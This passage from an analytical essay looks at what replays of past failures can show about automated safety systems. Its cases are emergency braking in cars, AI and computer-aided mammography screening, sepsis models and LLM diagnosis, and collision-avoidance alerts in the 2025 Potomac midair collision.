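| Real crashes (134) | 84% | 75% | none to test |
| Near-crashes (131) | 91% | 85% | 28 basic, about 25 with steering |
| Everyday driving (378) | 97% | 89% | 4 for each system |

The same basic system failed to avoid 16% of the real crashes but only 3% of the crashes created from everyday driving.

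The generated crashes were easier mainly because the cars closed on each other slowly. At the start of the event, the difference in speed was at most 10 km/h in 13% of the real crashes, compared with 75% of those generated from near-crashes and 89% of those generated from everyday driving. Olleja adds that in more than half of the real crashes, the car in front hadn't been braking. The driver behind had caught up with a slow or stationary vehicle, for instance at the end of a traffic jam. The method can't generate such crashes because it starts from a car that brakes.

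The three sets differ in other ways too. The real crashes all involved a suspected injury, and the near-crashes were American and mostly happened on slower roads. The gap between 84% and 91% could also be chance, and Olleja and colleagues describe those two results as similar, but the gap between 84% and 97% is too large to be chance. It would probably be wider with a more realistic driver model, because a sleeping driver is close to the worst case and drivers who merely glance away would produce milder crashes.

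The last column of the table is the closest this study comes to measuring new harms. Judged on crashes alone, the basic system is clearly better, because 22 of the real crashes would still happen with it, compared with 34 with the other system. The disadvantage of braking early shows up only in events that drivers had handled themselves. Here it was small, and some of the 28 interventions may have been welcome, because near-crashes are dangerous. But a developer who looked only at crashes would always prefer the system that brakes sooner. A car that braked hard whenever another vehicle was in front of it would avoid almost every rear-end crash in the record, but it would repeatedly be hit by the cars behind.

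Replaying the wrong set of crashes affects the break-even calculation less than leaving out new harms does. If these percentages applied to deaths, a system that prevented 84% could cause 0.92 new deaths per 100 million miles and still break even, and one that prevented 97% could cause 1.07. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in N, which could be almost anything.

### Censuses, weights and uneventful cases

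One response is to replay every failure instead of a selection, which prevents a developer from choosing convenient cases. NHTSA describes its database as a census of fatal crashes in the United States, and Waymo's researchers attempted a small census for Chandler. But such a census still contains only failures, so even a perfect replay of every fatal crash in the country would leave N unknown.

Weighting can correct for a record that contains the wrong mix of events. Suppose software prevents 60% of severe crashes and 95% of minor ones, and severe crashes make up 80% of the record but only 20% of all crashes. The software prevents 67% of the crashes in the record, but 88% once they are weighted to match the mix of all crashes. Olleja and colleagues suggest weighting generated crashes by type in a similar way. But weighting only works for types of event that are in the record, so it can't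 account for the catch-up crashes that the Chalmers method couldn't generate, or the conflicts that ended safely.

The remaining option is to replay events in which nothing went wrong. Olleja argues that tests of automated driving should include less critical situations, because the system is responsible for the whole drive, not only for emergencies. In a matched design, researchers would match each crash with conflicts of the same type that drivers had handled at similar places and times of day, then run the software on both. Without matching, the comparison could be unfair because the uneventful cases might come from easier roads.

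The sample of uneventful cases has to be much larger than the sample of crashes. In the example with 100 crashes in 100,000 conflicts, software that prevents 90 of those crashes breaks even if it causes 90 new ones in the other 99,900 conflicts. If researchers tested one uneventful case per crash and the software handled all 100, it could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, or about 2,950 new crashes. Showing that it would cause fewer than 90 would take about 3,300 uneventful cases without a crash. Simulating that many takes little effort and is far easier than driving 303 million miles. For deaths, researchers would need far more cases, over three million if one conflict in a million killed someone.

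They would also have to know how many real conflicts each case represents, because matching deliberately favours the places where people crash. Aviation researchers approach this with statistical models of how aircraft encounter one another. Replays of ordinary driving are also needed to find conflicts that the car itself starts, such as when it brakes for a shadow on an empty road.

Nuro's replay of about 250,000 ordinary miles produced about two expected collisions in conflicts that the software had started, or roughly 800 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 382 collisions per 100 million miles, with an allowance for unreported crashes. The comparison is too rough to show that the software's new collisions alone would outnumber all those that human drivers cause, because Nuro's figure rests on only six simulated conflicts and the human rate is a national average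 that includes long stretches of easy motorway. It does show that new harms can be large enough to determine whether the software is safer overall.

Uneventful replays depend even more on the simulator than replays of crashes do, because the reconstruction contains no danger and any failure must come from the automated car itself. If the simulated sensors never fail, as in the Chandler study, the software could pass all 3,300 cases and still cause new crashes on the road.

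## Medicine: rereading the cases that doctors missed

In medicine, a replay often needs no simulator, because researchers can give an AI system the same stored X-ray that the doctor read and check whether it finds the tumour. But in most hospitals the AI only advises the doctor, so when it marks a missed cancer in a replay, the patient would have benefited only if the doctor had acted on the mark. Medicine is therefore a good test of the fifth premise, that people don't change their behaviour in ways that undo the gain. Breast screening has the longest history of such replays. Researchers have been rereading missed cancers with software since the 1990s, and others have measured what happened when clinics used it.

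### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) describes a replay of missed cancers with an early CAD system. The researchers collected the mammograms that had led to the diagnosis of 1,083 cancers at 13 facilities. For 427 of these, they also had the woman's previous mammogram. With hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of the earlier films. Panels of radiologists, reading blind, judged that in 115 of those cases the woman should have been called back for more tests. The CAD system marked the cancer on 89 of the 115 films (77%).

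Burhenne counts the 427 cancers as found and the 115 as missed, so the original radiologists had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) of 79%. If they had acted on every correct mark the system made, their sensitivity would have been 95%. The system also didn't seem to increase false alarms, because 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before they had it and 7.6% afterwards. But nobody counted how many more cancers those 14 radiologists found.

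Promising results on sets of old mammograms had already led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the first such system, ImageChecker, in June 1998. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), the radiologist was to read the images first and only then look at the system's marks. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported to doctors that the device raised detection from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88.

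The approval of a rival product, Second Look, relied heavily on a replay described in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002). The manufacturer had three radiologists independently reread 377 earlier mammograms of women who later turned out to have cancer. In 177 cases, at least one radiologist picked out the place where the cancer later appeared. The software marked 111 of those 177.

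The manufacturer then allowed for doctors who would see a correct mark and dismiss it. If only one of the three radiologists had picked out a cancer, a mark on it counted as a third of a cancer found. This reduced the 111 to about 80. Dividing that by all 306 cancers that might have been visible in hindsight gave a reduction of at least 26% in missed cancers, a far more cautious estimate than 77%.

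Even 26% may have been too high. At least one of the three radiologists wanted further tests in 313 of the 377 cases, or 83%. In the manufacturer's trial in working clinics, radiologists wanted them for about 17% of women. If three people each picked 17% of images at random, together they would pick about 43%. The replayed images contained more to find than ordinary ones, but the panel was probably also more suspicious than a radiologist on a normal day. In the clinic trial, the marks led radiologists to follow up only 20 more of the 3,946 women. The FDA's summary does not give the number of cancers among those 20.

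### What happened when clinics used it

The software spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. In 2001, American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008, they used it for 74% of those given to Medicare patients, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016, more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system.

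The expected benefit of computer-aided detection (CAD) did not appear in clinical use. At seven facilities in three states that began using CAD between 1998 and 2002, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies increased by 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. Sensitivity seemed to improve, but there were only 156 cancers in the period after the change, so this could easily be chance. Lehman and colleagues later compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, at 66 facilities, and found that CAD brought no improvement on any measure.

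| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between facilities or patients could hide a small benefit, but they would be unlikely to hide one anywhere near 77% of missed cancers. Inexperience with CAD doesn't seem to explain the result either, because Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year of using it and still found no difference.

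The number of false marks probably explains much of the gap. Lehman and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which CAD lets radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, they would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A radiologist who has dismissed thousands of marks will be inclined to dismiss the correct one too. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* also attributes the disappointing results to false marks, with one or two in each case.

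Some radiologists may also have trusted the software too much. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

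CAD's benefit can disappear if radiologists ignore correct marks and rely too much on the absence of marks. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a radiologist working alone finds 80. CAD marks 77% of the 20 missed cancers, or about 15, and the radiologist acts on a quarter of those marks, which adds about four. But Second Look failed to mark 15% of the cancers that radiologists had found, so CAD would leave 12 of the other 80 unmarked. If the radiologist now overlooks a third of those 12 because they have no mark, four cancers are lost and the total is still about 80. These four are new harms, and a replay of missed cancers leaves them out because the radiologist working alone had found them.

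In its summary for Second Look, the FDA assumes that this can't happen if the radiologist completes an unaided reading first, as the label requires. That may be right, but a busy radiologist has a reason to skip ahead to the marks. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, and these radiologists read relatively few mammograms without CAD.

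In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the study, Fenton argued that society should wait to invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies prove that they work in practice. By then, CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

### Rereading interval cancers

Today's systems are much better than the CAD of the 1990s. They use neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms, and they produce far fewer false marks. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.12 false marks per healthy woman for a Google system, compared with 1.59 per case for traditional CAD in an earlier British study. The failure of CAD therefore doesn't prove that the newer systems will fail.

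Most replays of these systems use interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and a good programme has few of them. Researchers run the AI on the earlier examination that radiologists had called normal.

*AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one such replay. Manisha Bahl and colleagues ran a system from the company Lunit on the earlier scans of 224 women with interval cancers, and it located 73 of the cancers (32.6%). The researchers used a strict test, counting only marks at the exact site of the later cancer. The system also wrongly flagged about 14% of 333 healthy women whom radiologists had cleared.

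That 14% matters because interval cancers are rare. If two in every 1,000 screened women go on to have one, the system would locate about 0.65 of those two cancers and flag about 140 healthy women, which is more than 200 false alarms for each cancer it locates. A programme couldn't recall all of these women, so somebody would have to look at the flagged images and dismiss nearly all of them, much as radiologists did with CAD.

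Another approach is to predict who is at risk without claiming to see a tumour. RSNA's *AI Tool Identifies Women at High Risk of Interval Breast Cancer* describes a British replay in which a system called Mirai scored 134,217 negative mammograms from women of whom 524 later had an interval cancer. The 20% of women with the highest scores included 222 of the 524, or 42.4%. If a programme called back that group for more imaging, it would recall 200 of every 1,000 women to find 1.7 cancers, or about 118 recalls per cancer (121 using the exact counts). A stricter cut-off needs fewer recalls per cancer but finds fewer cancers.

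| Women called back | Interval cancers among them | Women called back per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 19 (3.6%) | 71 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 76 (14.5%) | 88 |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 137 (26.1%) | 98 |
| Highest-scoring 20% | 222 (42.4%) | 121 |

The true figure would probably be higher, because the table assumes that the extra imaging finds every cancer. Britain screens women every three years, and a tumour diagnosed in the third year may have been too small to find at the screening, or not there at all. Fiona Gilbert, one of the researchers, pointed out that recalling 20% of the women screened in Britain would require the capacity to scan 440,000 women.

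A randomised trial has since tested this kind of use with a different system. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial in which an AI picked out 1,315 women with negative mammograms but a high predicted risk. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 of the women offered MRI had an interval cancer, a large invasive tumour or cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 of the others. The rate of interval cancers alone was 19.4 per 1,000 lower in the MRI group, or one fewer for about every 52 women.

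If the two groups were about equal in size, these rates come from only about 3 and 17 women, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. All the women had high AI scores, so the trial shows what MRI does for such women, not whether the AI selects them better than another method would. Still, it is encouraging that a flag led to a useful result when it triggered a new test rather than a second look at an image radiologists had already called normal.

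### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested the more common use, in which AI helps radiologists read the mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the AI group, a system called Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical according to Femtech Insider, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using AI this way reduced their reading work by 44%.

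*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial in which the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of the interval, an 18% increase, just meets that standard.

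The 12% reduction reported in headlines is a difference of 11 women, 82 against 93, and could well be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it just includes a cut of a third but also includes no change. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial at these rates would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Other results were clearer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, with almost the same rate of false positives. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. AI-supported screening caught 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the rest might have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others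 might never have caused harm, and part of the difference may be chance.

The extra detections also account for most of the improvement in sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Higher sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

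England began a larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). British women wait longer between screenings, so more have interval cancers, about three per 1,000. If half of the women get AI-aided screening, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers.

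### Why a third flagged did not mean a third fewer

The Lunit replay and MASAI do not directly test each other, because they used different products and studied women from different countries with different screening schedules. In American programmes, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so a replay there includes cancers that a second reader in Europe might have caught. Even so, there are good reasons to expect the benefit in use to be smaller than the share of missed cancers that the software flagged in the replay.

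In the replay, the AI is added to whatever the radiologists had already done, so it can only increase the number of cancers found. In the MASAI trial, the AI advised one radiologist and, for most women in the AI group, also replaced the second. To find as many cancers as the control group, it had to make up for any that only the second radiologist would have noticed. The trial's main aim was to show that a screening programme could save work without missing more cancers, and it succeeded.

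Many interval cancers also show no visible sign at the earlier screening. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) sorts 148 American cases by what radiologists could see on the earlier mammogram. About 17% were reading errors, and 26% had faint signs that would have justified a recall. The rest had signs too faint to act on, were invisible or new, or were missed because of technical errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues judged that 37 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme had visible signs. If an AI found every visible cancer and doctors always believed it, it might therefore prevent about a third of interval cancers.

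In some replays, the AI flags a woman who has cancer but marks the wrong place on her scan. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's system flagged 25% of interval cancers in 115,973 British screenings, but only 58% of those flags were on the exact lesion. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI located 16 of 46 interval cancers correctly and marked the wrong place in another 11. A radiologist who saw healthy tissue at the marked place could reasonably dismiss the flag, but a replay that counts flagged women would record the cancer as found.

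The most direct evidence on how doctors respond to AI comes from Warren and colleagues, who included doctors in the replay. They took the records of about 45,600 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI. In British screening, a panel settles disagreements between readers in a step called arbitration, and some centres send every proposed recall to it. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 5,283 of these cases with access to the AI's marks. For comparison, they also arbitrated 3,449 cases based on the decisions of the two original human readers, without the AI.

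| Interval cancers flagged (136 in total) | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before arbitration | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| After arbitration | 5.9% | 8.8% |

The AI side of the comparison flagged about 23 more interval cancers than the human side before arbitration, but only about four more afterwards. The 32.4% is almost the same as the share in the Lunit replay, and less than a third of it remained after people made the final decision. Catching four more cancers out of 136 would reduce interval cancers by about 3%, which a trial the size of MASAI could not distinguish from zero.

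It would be unfair to blame the readers for this. They wrongly overruled the AI on 93 cancers, most of which nobody had found at the original screening. They also rightly overruled it 2,307 times when it recommended recalling a healthy woman, or about 25 times for each mistake. Experts had recorded the true location of 84 of the 93 cancers, and the AI had failed to mark that location in 36 of them. In another 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one place without cancer. Three quarters of the 93 women had older mammograms for comparison, which the AI does not use. If a suspicious spot has looked the same for three years, a reader has a good reason not to recall the woman.

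Some of the lost benefit may be recoverable. Warren and colleagues suggest showing how confident the AI is in each mark, letting it compare older images, and telling readers afterwards which of its flags turned out to be cancer. A programme could also recall a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident. That would catch some cancers that the AI flags but arbitration dismisses, though more healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

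Old images can also mislead developers about how the AI will behave in a clinic. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. It flagged 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled about 4% to 5%. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. If the system had been in use, readers would have seen many false alarms and might have learned to ignore it.

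### Replaying a treatment

Replaying a treatment decision is harder, because the patient's later condition depends on the treatment. If a doctor gave a low dose and the patient died, no record exists of what a high dose would have done. An open-loop replay can show that an AI would have chosen differently, but not whether the patient would have lived.

The best-known attempt to overcome this is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis partly with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. The researchers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps and classified each step by the patient's condition (one of 750 states) and treatment (one of 25 combinations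 of doses). The system learned from about 17,000 past admissions which doses tended to lead to survival, and the researchers tested it on about 79,000 others.

They could not give the AI's doses to past patients, so they looked for patients whose doctors had happened to choose similar ones and gave them more weight. For each patient, the weight is

w = product over all steps of π<sub>AI</sub>(a | s) / π<sub>doctor</sub>(a | s),

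where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s. The estimated survival under the AI is then Σ wY / Σ w, where Y is 1 for a patient who survived and 0 for one who died.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same state and need one decision. Doctors give 20 of them a high dose, and 14 survive. They give the other 80 a low dose, and 64 survive. If the AI would always choose the high dose, each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each of the 80 gets a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate under the AI is 70%, based only on the 20 patients who received the high dose.

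The number of useful patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour steps. If doctors agree with the AI half the time at each step, the chance that they agree at all 18 is about one in 262,000, so even 79,000 patients would probably not include a single complete match. Researchers can soften the AI's choices so that partial matches count a little, but a few patients still have most of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If ten of 1,000 patients have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only about 39, and the survival of two or three people can change the result.

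The weighting also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced the doctors. In the example, 70% of patients survived on the high dose and 80% on the low one, but doctors may have given the high dose to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody wrote down, such as having cold or mottled skin. The high dose could then have saved lives even though a larger share of the patients who received it died, and adding more records that omit the same signs would not correct the comparison.

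Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations. In 2018, Omer Gottesman and colleagues showed why this kind of evidence is weak. The same comparison also made a policy of choosing doses at random look good, as well as a policy of never giving treatment, even though sepsis clearly needs treatment. The sickest patients get the largest doses, so patients whose care differs greatly from the no-treatment policy are usually very ill.

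Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not be a prevented share, because it is an average for a group of patients and doesn't show which of the patients who died would have lived. It also describes what would happen if doctors followed the AI at every step, and judging by the London readers, they would not.

### Sepsis alerts and language models

An alarm is easier to replay than a treatment, because whether software would have raised it depends only on data that existed at the time. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis alarm from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model flagged 843 of them, or 33%. Doctors had already given most of the flagged patients antibiotics in time. The other 183 made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

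The researchers included every stay, not only the failures, so they could also count the false alarms. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or about 38 for each patient whom the doctors had missed. To help all 183 patients, doctors would have had to take every alert seriously, and even then antibiotics would not have saved every patient. Epic has since revised the model.

Large language models have made it possible to replay whole diagnoses. In 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft did this with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their system asked questions and ordered tests one at a time, and a second model revealed the findings from the published case. The system's most accurate configuration diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. Practising doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, and many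 of the cases would normally go to a specialist.

Not all of these difficult cases were misdiagnosed, but a replay of diagnostic errors would share the following problems. Someone who knew the answer wrote up each case and probably kept the details that turned out to matter, whereas a real doctor gets a confused history and many irrelevant complaints. If the system ordered a test that the original doctors had not, the second model had to invent a plausible result. A model may also have read the published case during training, which would be temporal leakage, although Nori and colleagues set aside the most recent cases to check for this.

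Doctors do not always use a language model's advice well. In an experiment that Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases based on real patients. Those who could consult GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who couldn't consult it. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better model doesn't help a doctor who disregards its answer.

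Results from clinics in Nairobi are more hopeful. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, where a language model checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool. Clinicians left many of the most serious warnings unresolved at first, but responded to more after the clinics coached them and tracked their use of the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

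## Aviation: from an earlier warning to an avoided collision

A cockpit alert, like a mark on a mammogram, helps only if somebody acts on it. Accident investigators often replay a crash to see whether a different alert would have given the crew more time. Their replay of a 2025 collision over Washington is unusually well documented, and it shows how much else has to happen after an earlier warning for a collision to be avoided.

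At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines was seconds from landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The helicopter was following a published route along the river, close to the approach path for the jet's runway. Its instructor pilot had twice told the controller that the crew had the jet in sight, but according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the crew did not know a collision was coming.

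The jet carried TCAS II, a collision avoidance system required on large airliners. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and gives pilots two kinds of message. A traffic alert, spoken as "Traffic, traffic", prompts them to look for another aircraft. Pilots must promptly obey an avoidance command, such as "Climb, climb", even if the controller has told them something else. The jet's crew got a traffic alert 19 seconds before the collision. No command followed, because TCAS II gives none to an aircraft descending below 900 feet.

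### What the investigators simulated

The investigators wanted to know what information other equipment would have given the two crews. The simplest candidate was ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Aircraft near busy American airports generally have to broadcast their positions, but they aren't required to have equipment that receives these broadcasts. The investigators applied ADS-B In's alert rules to the recorded flight paths. This was an open-loop replay, meaning that the simulated alerts didn't change either aircraft's path.

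They also had alerts simulated for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the system designed to succeed TCAS II. In the simulation, its traffic alert came 8 seconds earlier than the existing system's (Wagner, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*).

| Equipment | Alert | Seconds before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In on the jet | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | 59 |
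| ADS-B In on the jet | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | 35 |
| Tablet app in the helicopter | "Traffic, 12 o'clock, 2 nautical miles, 500 feet above" | 48 |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Traffic alert | about 27 |
| TCAS II on the jet (real) | "Traffic, traffic" | 19 |

These times are about as reliable as a replay can produce, because the alert rules are public and fixed, and radar and flight recorders captured where both aircraft were. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, but radar was tracking it, and ground stations could relay the radar position to a receiver on the jet. The times don't show how the pilots would have responded.

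### From the alert to the manoeuvre

For an alert to prevent a collision, it has to sound, the crew has to notice it, believe it and choose the right manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre has to work. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the alert prevents 59% of collisions, and at 80% it prevents 33%. The simulation of ADS-B In covers only the first step.

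The helicopter crew may not have noticed the 48-second alert. They had tablets running the app in the table, and at least one was connected to a portable receiver during the flight, so the alert may have appeared on a screen. But their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets. Pilots from the same battalion told investigators that they strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not look at them on low-level routes, because the flying was too demanding. The helicopter was also only 9 feet above the height at which the app stops giving spoken alerts.

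The jet's crew were just as busy when the real alert sounded at about 450 feet. According to Homendy in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the captain was turning to line up with the runway, while the first officer was checking the approach and watching another plane that was about to take off across their path. Neither mentioned the alert.

To see how much attention pilots could spare, investigators had two crews from the same airline fly the approach in a simulator, with a traffic alert at about the same point. They told the crews beforehand to look for traffic for five seconds after the alert. On a ten-point workload scale, one crew gave ratings of 5 and 4. Both members of the other crew gave a 7, meaning the workload was intolerable, and their captain broke off the landing because the plane was too high. On the night of the accident, a climb at that moment might have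 saved the jet without anyone having seen the helicopter. One captain said he looked to the right only because he knew about the accident. The pilots in the Flight 1549 simulations also had the advantage of knowing what had happened.

A crew that notices an alert may still not believe it. One second before the real alert, the jet's crew could hear the controller ask the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight, and a few seconds later approve the helicopter's plan to keep clear of the jet. Homendy points out that this could have reassured them. As with mammograms, false alarms also give people reason to doubt a genuine one. The controller had a separate conflict alarm, which was audible in the background of 18 radio transmissions in the half-hour before the crash. The NTSB cites research in which 81–87% of such alarms were nuisance alarms.

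The jet's crew also had to see the helicopter before manoeuvring, because their airline's manual did not allow them to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. For nine seconds after the alert, the helicopter's lights were hard to tell apart from the city lights behind it. ADS-B In would not have changed that rule, and federal guidance states that such displays are not meant for collision avoidance unless specifically certified for it. The main objection to relying on the simulated alerts is that showing a crew where the other aircraft is does not by itself move either aircraft out of the way.

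Still, an alert with a direction and 40 more seconds of warning would probably have helped. The NTSB cites flight trials in which traffic alerts made pilots' searches eight times as effective, and the crew would have had time to question the controller. The board's report concludes that a display with directional symbols "could have enabled" the jet's crew to act earlier. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports a stronger claim from the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision. That is plausible, since two crews with most of a minute each would have several chances to react, but the simulations can't establish it.

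Better alerts were only one possible remedy. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. If it had done so earlier, avoiding the collision would not have depended on anyone noticing an alert.

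### Commands near the ground

A pilot who gets an avoidance command does not need to find the other aircraft first, but TCAS II withholds these commands at low altitude. The designers set the limit decades ago because planes waiting beside the runway set off commands in planes coming in to land. Transponders at the time could not indicate whether an aircraft was in the air. Modern ones can, but nobody adjusted the limit, and ACAS Xa has the same one so that it works in a way pilots already know.

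MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop both systems, simulated the Washington encounter with lower limits. It ran each set-up at least 100 times, varying the errors in the measured positions. Because the simulation did not include the aircraft's dimensions, the laboratory counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In general, about one near-collision in ten is an actual collision.

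| Change | Fall in the risk of a near-collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, commands allowed down to 300 feet | more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, commands allowed down to 300 feet | more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a draft version for helicopters, on the Black Hawk | more than 50% |

This is a much stronger result than an earlier traffic alert, because the simulated jet or helicopter changes its path. But the simulated pilots always obeyed within five seconds. According to FAA figures reported by The Air Current, an aviation news site, 65% of pilots comply with commands to climb and 70% with commands to descend, and far fewer comply close to the ground. If a command to climb removes 90% of the risk when pilots obey and none when they don't, then with 65% compliance it removes about 59% of the risk on average. This crew may have been more likely to comply, since their airline trained them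 to respond promptly, and the NTSB thinks they probably would have.

The 300-foot limit also suits this crash. The jet was at about 450 feet when the real alert sounded, and it collided at about 278 feet. If it descended steadily, it passed 300 feet only two or three seconds before the collision, so commands would have been possible for nearly the whole encounter. With a 400-foot limit, they would have stopped about 13 seconds before the collision. Two aircraft that met at 150 feet might get no help with either limit.

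A replay of one collision also can't show how often a lower limit would lead to commands that send pilots into a sudden climb for no reason during the most demanding part of a flight, but replays of other recorded encounters could. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two of the routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Nearly all of these encounters ended safely. Running the modified system on all of them would show how many unnecessary commands it would have given for each useful one. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate whether a lower limit is feasible, but did not recommend lowering it outright.

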